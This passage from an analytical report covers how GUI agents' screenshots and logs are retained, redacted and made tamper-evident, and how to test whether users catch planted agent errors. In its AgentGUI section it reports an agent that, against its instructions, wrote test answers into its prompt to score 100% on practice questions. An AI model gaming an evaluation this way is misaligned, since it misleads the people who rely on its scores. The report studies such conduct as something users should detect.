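The current cloud browser has a secure form for signing in. OpenAI doesn't store the username and password, and the model can't see them. The signed-in session remains available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. Information from websites falls under the user's general data settings. The help page gives no separate period for screenshots, so a user can't find out there how long a picture of the passenger form will be kept.

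Deleting one thing may also leave another behind:

| What the user does | What can remain |
|---|---|
| Deletes a file from a project | The file, for up to 30 days, or longer for security or legal reasons, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. A copy in the user's file library needs separate deletion. |
| Uses a temporary chat | A copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* |
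| Chats while signed out in the browser's Incognito mode | The chat, separate from the user's account, for 30 days to detect abuse, according to OpenAI |

How long a record is kept matters less if few people can read it. OpenAI allowed a limited number of staff and outside service providers to view ChatGPT agent content, including screenshots, to investigate abuse or security incidents, answer support requests or handle legal matters. They could also view it to improve OpenAI's models, unless the user had opted out. OpenAI logged each access.

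Such terms don't guarantee that users know who is reading their conversations. In a proposed class action in September 2026, two ChatGPT users alleged that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). This is only an allegation, but a sentence about "trusted service providers" on a help page is easy to miss.

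### When a court stops the deletions

In May 2025, a court order stopped OpenAI from keeping its 30-day deletion promise. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. According to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, these included chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws gave people a right to erase.

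The order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and most business use through OpenAI's programming interface. It didn't affect Enterprise or Edu customers. It also didn't affect customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had not stored their prompts or answers.

OpenAI asked the court to reconsider its order to preserve user data and lost. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some people would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The order also delayed deletion for millions of people who had ordinary reasons to delete a chat.

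OpenAI's general duty to preserve data ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement that the court approved in October. The agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, but Maatman and colleagues report that it added targeted preservation for some accounts. OpenAI still had to keep some of the data from April to September. ChatGPT agent launched in July 2025, so the stored data may include agent runs, though OpenAI didn't mention screenshots in its statement.

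The next question was who could read the logs. OpenAI had tens of billions of them and offered the publishers a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. It later proposed to hand over only the conversations that a search linked to the publishers' work. The court ordered it to produce the full sample, and Judge Stein upheld that decision on 5 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

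Stein relied partly on users having given OpenAI their data voluntarily. That reasoning would apply less well to agents' screenshots, since the sister whose email appeared on screen did not give OpenAI her data. Removing names from an agent's log also protects people less than it might seem to. A record without a name can still contain a route, exact dates, a fare and the time of purchase, which may be enough for someone who knows the traveller to recognise them.

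Deleting logs carries its own legal risk. In July 2026, the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI, and their lawyer accused it of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). Their motion alleges that OpenAI misdescribed logs it had already de-identified and made searchable (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI calls the allegations false and says it limits log sharing to protect users.

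On 14 August, OpenAI asked the judge to reject sanctions that could bar it from relying on the 20-million-chat sample (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The judge does not seem to have ruled yet.

Maatman and colleagues suggest designing systems so that staff can pause deletion by user, region or product, which is useful advice for a company building an agent. Without that ability, one dispute could force the company to keep every user's screenshots. Not creating a record is the surest protection, but it leaves the company with nothing to show a user who disputes a £24 charge.

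### Microsoft Recall and the local archive

Keeping the log on the user's computer would avoid building one huge archive at the company, but Microsoft's experience with Recall shows that this is difficult. Recall takes frequent screenshots of a user's activity on a Windows PC and makes them searchable. This creates much the same record as a GUI agent that saves every screen, though Recall isn't a GUI agent itself.

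Microsoft planned to release Recall in June 2024 but postponed it several times after security concerns. La Opinión's *Windows Recall vuelve a quedar en evidencia y confirma los peores temores* (2026) describes the redesign. Users now had to turn Recall on themselves, and Microsoft encrypted the data in a protected part of the system that opened only after a Windows Hello check, such as a fingerprint.

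In 2026, the security researcher Alexander Hagenah released a tool that gets around this without breaking the encryption. It waits in the background until the user opens Recall and passes the check, then extracts the stored data, which can include timestamped messages, emails, documents and browsing history. PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* reports his view that Recall's encrypted storage is strong but the protection around it is weak.

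Microsoft investigated and concluded that the tool didn't bypass a security boundary, citing a time limit on each authorisation and protection against rapid repeated queries. Microsoft may well be right by its own definition, because the tool uses access that the user has just granted. But users who press a fingerprint reader to look up one old web page surely don't mean to give a hidden program access to everything else.

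Microsoft has since begun testing a different tool for Windows 11. According to *Windows 11 tem novo Recall e desta vez não vai espiar nada* (Simões, 2026), it resembles Recall but drops the continuous monitoring. TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* calls it Context Vault and reports that some people still hate the idea.

An agent's local log could be safer than Recall's because it would cover only the agent's tasks. But the user would lose it if their laptop broke, and a company couldn't investigate a fault using a log it didn't have. Products should also use the word "local" carefully. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis* distinguishes cloud conversations, which sync across devices, from local ones, which "stay on your computer". That describes where the conversation is saved, but doesn't establish that the model processes every screenshot there.

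### Redaction that leaves useful evidence

Redaction at capture means removing private details from a screenshot before the product saves it or sends it anywhere. The user keeps most of the visual record, but redaction failures add up over a run.

Recall that PrivWeb's classifier was 72.5% accurate on ID information. If a passport number appears in three screenshots and the redactor has an independent 72.5% chance of catching it each time, the chance that at least one copy survives is:

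1 − 0.725³ = 62%

A redactor that catches 95% of copies of sensitive data would leave at least one behind in about 14% of runs that log three copies, if its errors were independent. Real errors aren't independent, since a redactor that can't read one form of the data will probably fail on that form again.

*PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurements, though they cover what agents send to a remote model, not what companies store. It addresses two common faults. A detector may find only part of a private detail, such as a surname without the first name, so PrivacyGuard reconstructs and replaces the whole detail. The same detail may also appear in different forms, such as "Sam Lee" and "LEE, S.", so PrivacyGuard links both to one placeholder.

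Over five-turn sessions, PrivacyGuard leaked between 34% and 83% less than the closest earlier system, depending on the setup. The score for recognising the same detail in different forms rose from 0.04 to 0.81. On Android tasks that agents could finish only by using the placeholders, completions rose from 8 to 17 out of 30 in one test and from 7 to 20 out of 30 in another. These gains are large, but some details still leaked and at least a third of the tasks in each test still failed.

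Linked placeholders would help a log's readers too. If the log blacks out every name, they can't check whether the agent booked the ticket for the right passenger. "PERSON_1" in both the request and the booking shows that the names matched. Anyone investigating a mistyped passport digit would still need the airline's copy, because the placeholder hides both the number and the error.

The timing of redaction also matters. If a company redacts only the stored copy, the agent can still work from the full screen, but the company has already received the private details. *CAPED* (2026) argues for deciding on the phone what to protect, because a cloud service can't make that choice without first receiving the data. CAPED selects which elements to show the remote agent, since masking everything would remove the buttons and labels the agent needs. *MaskClaw* likewise decides on a trusted device whether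 to allow, mask or ask, though each question gives the user another request to answer, which they may ignore.

*GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) measures the effect of masking by comparing how often an agent completes its tasks with and without it. A team needs a different test to know whether its redacted logs are useful as evidence. It could give reviewers redacted logs of disputed bookings and count how often they reach the same answer as reviewers with the originals.

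### Smaller records and shorter lives

A structured event records chosen facts instead of a picture. For step 41, it could be "Extras page: insurance selected before arrival; total £187 to £211; clicked Continue." That takes up a few hundred bytes and leaves out the rest of the page. It can also include things that a screenshot misses, such as the invisible form field in the attack that Liao and colleagues designed.

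But structured events leave out whatever the designer didn't expect to need. If the airline hid the option to decline insurance in pale grey text, a record of the boxes ticked and the total price wouldn't show it. Structured data can also expose private information, even without pictures. The code behind an inbox page includes the sister's subject line, just as a screenshot does.

Another option is to keep the richer data for less time. Under the earlier assumptions, keeping all screenshots for seven days would cost about $34,000 a month. Also keeping the text and three important screenshots from each task for 180 days would bring the monthly total to about $120,000, or 13% of the cost of keeping everything. After three weeks, the user could still prove what the payment page looked like, but not which other flights were listed.

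For any record the company keeps, the user also needs some assurance that nobody has changed it. A tamper-evident digest can provide that. A digest is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and any change to the data almost certainly produces a different code. Each step's digest includes the one before it:

digest of step *n* = H(digest of step *n* − 1, record of step *n*)

H is the function that calculates each digest. Altering step 41 changes its digest and every later one. At 32 bytes each, the digests for 60 steps take up less than 2 KB, and storing the whole service's digests for 180 days would cost about $70 a month.

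The company could still rewrite the record and recalculate the entire chain, so it has to send the final digest somewhere it can't edit, such as the user's email receipt. Digests also can't show that the original record was true, or bring back a deleted screenshot. An attacker could recover a passport number from a digest by trying every possible nine-digit number until one matched, so the product should mix a long random value into each record before computing its digest.

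Access limits protect the records that have to remain readable. A support worker handling the £24 complaint needs the extras and payment pages, but not the user's other bookings. If the worker can open only that run, with the user's permission and for a limited time, a curious or careless employee can do less damage. These limits slow investigations, especially when a fault affects many users at once, and they don't protect records from a court order.

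### A retention table for the flight booking

The table below is a proposal for a consumer agent not covered by the high-risk rules. Its main deadline is 120 days after the return flight, because card schemes commonly give customers about that long to dispute a charge. The seven-day period is a judgement about how soon most people would notice a problem.

| Record | How long | Who can read it | What the company or user loses |
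|---|---|---|---|
| Request, result and receipt | Until the user deletes them | The user | Very little |
| Structured events, including price changes and preselected options | 120 days after the return flight | The user, and support staff for a complaint | The appearance of most pages |
| Permission requests, with their exact wording and the answers | 120 days after the return flight | The user, and support staff for a complaint | Very little |
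| Redacted screenshots of the extras, payment and confirmation pages | 120 days after the return flight | The user, and support staff for a complaint | The masked details |
| All other screenshots and page text | 7 days | The user, and security staff for an incident | Evidence about rejected flights |
| Reasoning text | 7 days | The user, and engineers with the user's permission | Clues to faults that surface later |
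| Passport and card numbers | Not in the log, only placeholders | Nobody | Proof of a mistyped digit |
| Signed-in airline session | Until the booking ends | Nobody | The convenience of staying signed in |
| Digests | As long as the records they cover | The user, and anyone checking the log | Nothing, if the records include random values |

When the user complains on day 21, most of the screenshots have been deleted. The support worker can still see that the airline had ticked the insurance box, that the total rose by £24 and that the agent continued. The stored payment request shows whether the user had a fair chance to notice the extra charge. If it listed the insurance, the user approved the charge, but if it showed only "Pay £211", the log is evidence against the company, which is a good reason to email the user the final digest.

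The complaint should also pause deletion for this booking until somebody has resolved it. The user's other bookings can expire on schedule.

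## Testing whether users understand what they see

Suppose the user approved a payment request that listed the £24 insurance. The log would show that the insurance was on the screen, but not whether the user read that line or knew they could remove the insurance. To find that out, a product team has to give people a test that includes mistakes for them to find.

A full test has five steps, here for the Lisbon booking:

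1. **Write down what users must be able to say or do.** They should be able to say what the £211 buys, who received the passport number and whether they can still cancel. They should also be able to remove the insurance before paying. Settle the correct answers before the test, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.
2. **Plant known errors and overreach among ordinary actions.** In some bookings, the agent leaves the insurance ticked, picks the wrong Friday or sends the passport number to an unrecognised company. The other actions, including some payments and passport submissions, are ones the user needs.
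3. **Count both kinds of mistake.** Record how many planted problems users stop and how many necessary actions they refuse. Someone who refuses everything catches every error but never gets to Lisbon.
4. **Ask comprehension questions.** Wait until the run is over, because a question about insurance during the booking would give the error away. Ask what happened and what could happen next, such as whether the agent can now buy another flight without asking.
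5. **Repeat the test after several weeks of ordinary use.** Use new errors of similar difficulty. Include some people who take only the later test, since taking the first one may make people more careful.

### How many errors to plant, and how obvious

Planted errors can differ in difficulty far more than a team expects. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding study, participants fixed the hidden defect in 8% of attempts at one task and 75% at another, a gap that piloting hadn't revealed. A team that had planted only one of those defects could have concluded that people catch almost no errors or that they catch most of them. Teams can reduce this risk by planting several errors, from obvious to subtle, and using the same set for every interface.

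Task order may also affect the results. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This is weak evidence because only six people contributed to the second figure, but an obvious error just before a subtle one could make an interface look better than it is. Varying the order between participants reduces that risk.

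Deciding what share of the actions should be wrong is harder. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* describes a phishing test with 20 fraudulent and 20 genuine emails, an even split that measures both missed frauds and false alarms efficiently. But when problems are rare, people miss more of them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people searched for a target that was present in either 50% or 1% of trials. They missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones.

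In Yan's simulated day, 7 of the 18 actions were overreach, which is surely a much higher rate than a usable product would have. People would probably catch a smaller share of overreach in everyday use. But a more realistic test would take longer. At one error per 100 actions, a participant would need to supervise about 12 bookings of 60 steps each to encounter seven errors.

A product could also regularly plant harmless test errors to keep its users alert. Researchers have tried this with people who search for rare targets, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve detection more than having two people read each scan. Planted errors measure attention well, but it isn't clear that they improve it.

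### Sensitivity and a lean towards yes

Users who stop few planted errors may be unable to recognise them, or may recognise them fairly well but be reluctant to refuse. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes between these explanations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems.

For permission requests, a hit is refusing an action that is overreach, and a false alarm is refusing an action the task needs. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the user tells the two apart. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence of a problem the user needs before refusing. If H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate:

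d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the user refuses necessary actions as often as overreaching ones. A positive c means that the user leans towards approval, and a negative c means that they lean towards refusal. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the same convention for language models that oversee other models.

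The people in Yan's study who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of overreach and refused 5.9% of required actions. That gives:

z(0.596) = 0.24 and z(0.059) = −1.56

d′ = 0.24 − (−1.56) = 1.80

c = −½ × (0.24 − 1.56) = 0.66

They could tell overreach from necessary actions fairly well, but they leaned towards approval. The table shows what the same sensitivity would produce with other criteria:

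| Criterion | Overreach blocked | Necessary actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no lean) | 82% | 18% |
| 0.66 (Yan's group) | 60% | 6% |
| 1.43 (stronger lean towards approval) | 30% | 1% |

The bottom row may be closer to everyday use. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets have fewer hits and fewer false alarms because they become less willing to report a target. Users could therefore catch half as much overreach without getting worse at recognising it.

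A team can also use d′ and c to choose a remedy. If d′ is low, the request probably needs a clearer description. If d′ is reasonable but c is high, showing fewer requests might help more than rewording them.

These figures are calculated from pooled data, and Yan does not report them. The calculation treats 34 people and 18 actions as one person facing one kind of decision, but the group approved 88% of calls to the airport and only 21% of public posts about the trip. Leaving out the airport call, which was arguably harmless, raises the share of overreach blocked to 68% and d′ to 2.0, and lowers c to 0.55.

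The choice of ordinary actions matters just as much. In the group with model review, the model had already allowed eight of the 11 required actions. Participants refused about 11% of the requests for the other three, which gives a d′ of only 1.3. The model may have removed the easiest decisions, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean these participants were less perceptive.

The calculation also assumes that people apply one fixed standard. *Many phish in the 𝒞* criticises this assumption in phishing research. A user may, for example, read requests carefully in the morning and approve everything at midnight. Like an approval rate, c can't show why people said yes.

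### Six measures compared

Error detection is the most direct test of whether an interface protects people, but it doesn't explain their mistakes. Each of the other common measures adds something and has its own blind spot:

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Whether people like the interface | Whether they understood it |
| Confidence | How sure people feel | Whether they are right |
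| Quiz answers | Whether people can find, remember or predict particular facts | Whether they would have looked for those facts unprompted |
| Spoken explanations | What people think happened, including misunderstandings nobody expected | How much people know but don't mention |
| Error detection | Whether people stop a known problem | Why they missed one |
| Field telemetry (records of clicks, pauses and cancellations in normal use) | What people do over months with their own money and data | Whether they understood an action they approved |

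Satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure and probably the most misleading. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) split 189 people into three equal groups and had them learn when couples and single people should claim US Social Security pensions. After each of ten practice decisions, one group got a useful explanation, another got an explanation with no new information, and the third got none. Everyone then decided ten new cases without help.

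People who received useful explanations made smaller errors than those who received empty ones, but the two groups rated their explanations as equally satisfying. The evidence that useful explanations were better than none was weaker. People who received useful explanations earned higher bonuses for accuracy than those who received none, but the difference in average error wasn't statistically significant.

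People can feel informed because an explanation is there and sounds reasonable. They find out that it is uninformative only when they try to use it to predict the agent's next action or explain its last one, which ordinary users rarely have to do. Shymanski and colleagues cite research by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it.

However, people sometimes judge their own understanding correctly. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computing students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The agent's users scored substantially lower on a 12-question quiz about their own code. They also reported weaker understanding but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy, so a satisfaction survey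 would have favoured it.

Their quiz is a good model for agent products. Participants didn't know it was coming, and the questions covered both what was in their code and what would happen if part of it changed. The researchers also had two students answer sample questions without seeing the code. They got 38% right, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording didn't give the answers away. A team could run the same check on "Who received your passport number?", since most people would guess the airline without reading anything.

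Confidence ratings can mislead, because people in the checking studies became surer of wrong answers. Ratings of effort may be more useful if the team compares each person's ratings only with that person's other ratings. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed a hidden defect and 3.49 when they missed it, but people who generally gave themselves high ratings weren't noticeably more thorough than others.

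In the same study, neither the amount of typing and mouse movement nor heart and breathing measurements distinguished successful checks from failed ones, and eye tracking was unreliable. Participants went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect and 43% where they missed it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. At home, a long pause before approving a payment could equally mean that the user has stepped away.

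The researchers also tracked where each attempt failed. In 65 of 71 attempts, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test. In 40 they checked something relevant to the task's requirements, in 35 their check exposed the defect, and in 30 they recognised it. They fixed it in 26 of those 30, and in two other attempts by other routes. Most failures therefore came from checking the wrong thing. An interface could address this by pointing out what nobody has checked yet.

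### A timed quiz on agent traces

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) used a quiz to test how quickly people could find facts in a trace. They compared the AgentGUI dashboard, which lets users watch and redirect agents, with the standard dashboard for Hermes, an open-source agent.

The researchers recorded four agent runs that lasted between 19 and 40 minutes. In two, the agent trained a program to classify medical images, and in the other two it improved a prompt for answering medical questions. For each run, they wrote 14 or 15 questions about what the agent did, how long it spent on each part, what files it produced, which commands it ran and what went wrong.

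Eight people each answered questions about two runs, one in each dashboard. Half started with AgentGUI. Everyone had five minutes to explore each dashboard, and the quiz included directions to the relevant information.

| Measure | AgentGUI | Hermes dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 90 s | 145 s |
| Correct answers | 93% | 80% |

The researchers tested the time difference by swapping the two dashboards' labels within the eight participants' results in all 256 possible ways. Only six produced an average difference at least as large as the observed one, so p = 6/256 = 0.023. The accuracy difference was also statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it was partly due to one score of 50% with the older dashboard. Participants also reported less effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

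The result is good evidence that these eight people could look things up faster, but it doesn't show that they would notice a problem by themselves. One run contained real misconduct. The agent had written the answers to its practice questions into the prompt, against its instructions, and scored 100% on those questions but 42% on the final test. It would have been useful to also count how many people mentioned this before anyone asked.

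Writing a fair quiz is also difficult. After the study, Zhao and colleagues found that one question had no correct answer and two others had more than one defensible answer. They dropped the first question and accepted the alternative answers to the other two. Piloting the quiz with several people and no time limit would probably catch such questions earlier.

### Counting what people can explain

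In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe a spreadsheet agent's work in their own words. They built PISTA, an agent that pauses after each meaningful step, shows the formula it used and lets the user question or change it. They compared it with a version without these features, which made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

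Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one financial task with each version. After each task, they explained aloud what the agent had done and why. The researchers divided the explanations into segments and counted those that did any of the following:

- described a step or its outcome
- explained how a change came about
- mentioned a formula or piece of logic
- identified where the agent went wrong
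- named a particular column, cell or value

Explanations averaged 4.38 coded segments with PISTA and 2.94 with the simpler version (p = 0.015). Participants also rated the agent's changes as easier to identify with PISTA. But they completed almost the same share of the work, 53% with PISTA and 50% without it. They found an average of 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 without it, including problems that the tool flagged itself.

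Users' explanations can reveal misunderstandings that a quiz writer would not think to ask about. But the segment count measures how much people mention, not whether it is correct. PISTA also showed participants formulas and reasons, so some of the extra segments may repeat what they had just read.

Suppose one user says, "It found the cheapest direct flight, chose the 19:40, entered my passport number and paid £211." Another says, "It left the insurance on, so I paid £24 too much." The first explanation would probably score higher, although only the second user has understood the problem. Sabouri and colleagues found a similar difference in emphasis. Participants' explanations focused on errors with the simpler version and covered more steps, mechanisms and formulas with PISTA.

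A product team could keep the method but mark each statement as right or wrong against the log. It could also list the important facts in advance and count how many each participant leaves out. The people marking shouldn't know which interface a participant used.

### Why 8 or 16 people settle little

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new payment request raises the catch rate from 40% to 60%. It shows each version to a separate group, and each person sees one planted error. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

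(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² = 94.1

Reliably detecting the difference in catch rates between the two groups takes about 95 people per group, or 190 in total. With eight per group, the chance of detecting it is about 13%, and with 16 it is about 21%. If four of eight people catch the error, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from 16% to 84%.

A statistically significant result from such a small test would also probably overestimate the benefit, because with eight people per group, the observed gap has to be roughly 50 percentage points to reach significance.

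Giving each person several planted errors reduces the number of people needed, but seven decisions by one person don't tell the team as much as one decision each by seven people. Someone who misses the first error is more likely to miss the next. A standard approximation allows for this:

people per group = 94.1 × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ] / m

Here m is the number of planted errors per person, and ρ measures how alike one person's results are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than different people's results, and 1 if each person catches either all the errors or none.

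| Planted errors per person | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 4 | 24 | 38 | 59 |
| 7 | 14 | 30 | 54 |
| 20 | 5 | 23 | 50 |

With seven errors and a ρ of 0.2, the team needs about 30 people per group, close to the 34 to 44 in Yan's groups. Using 20 errors instead reduces that number by only seven and gives participants a lot of practice at spotting errors. Extra people or repeated trials also can't make up for a narrow choice of errors. For example, a test with only unwanted purchases can't show whether people would notice a leaked passport number.

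Having each person use both interfaces also helps, because it cancels out lasting differences between people. The AgentGUI and PISTA studies both did this, so the 95-per-group figure doesn't apply directly to them. Because it used this design and repeated its questions, the AgentGUI study could detect a large difference in speed with only eight people. It would have had much more trouble detecting a modest difference in how many people notice a rare error.

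Small studies are still good at finding problems. If 30% of users misunderstand a button, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight participants will misunderstand it. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that users misunderstood when and why they had to take over from an agent, although it had 9 to 13 people in each comparison and describes itself as underpowered for modest effects. A team can fix this misunderstanding without knowing exactly how common it is.

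### Artificial tasks and paid attention

Even a large test can give the wrong catch rate for everyday use. Yan's participants received $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. People paid to supervise an agent at least stay at the screen, whereas someone booking a flight at home may leave to cook dinner. Test participants may also suspect a trick. After learning that a solution had failed, one participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said this "made me think there might be a trap in the questions".

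Artificial tasks can also make people less careful. Another participant put in less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes", and would have checked more if the work had been serious. These influences work in opposite directions, so a team can't correct a laboratory result just by lowering it. The team can make the test more realistic by giving participants something else to do while the agent works, and by letting them keep whatever money the agent doesn't waste.

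The repeat test after several weeks can take place in the product. With users' permission, the team could occasionally insert a simulated request, such as an unwanted £24 extra, which the product would block even if the user approved it. The product should then immediately explain that the request was a test and that nobody has spent any money. The test measures attention during real use, when the user has other things to do. Simulated requests have to be rare, since each one takes up the user's time and could make them doubt genuine ones. They also shouldn't imitate frightening events, such as a leaked passport number, so the team would still have to test responses to those events in a laboratory.
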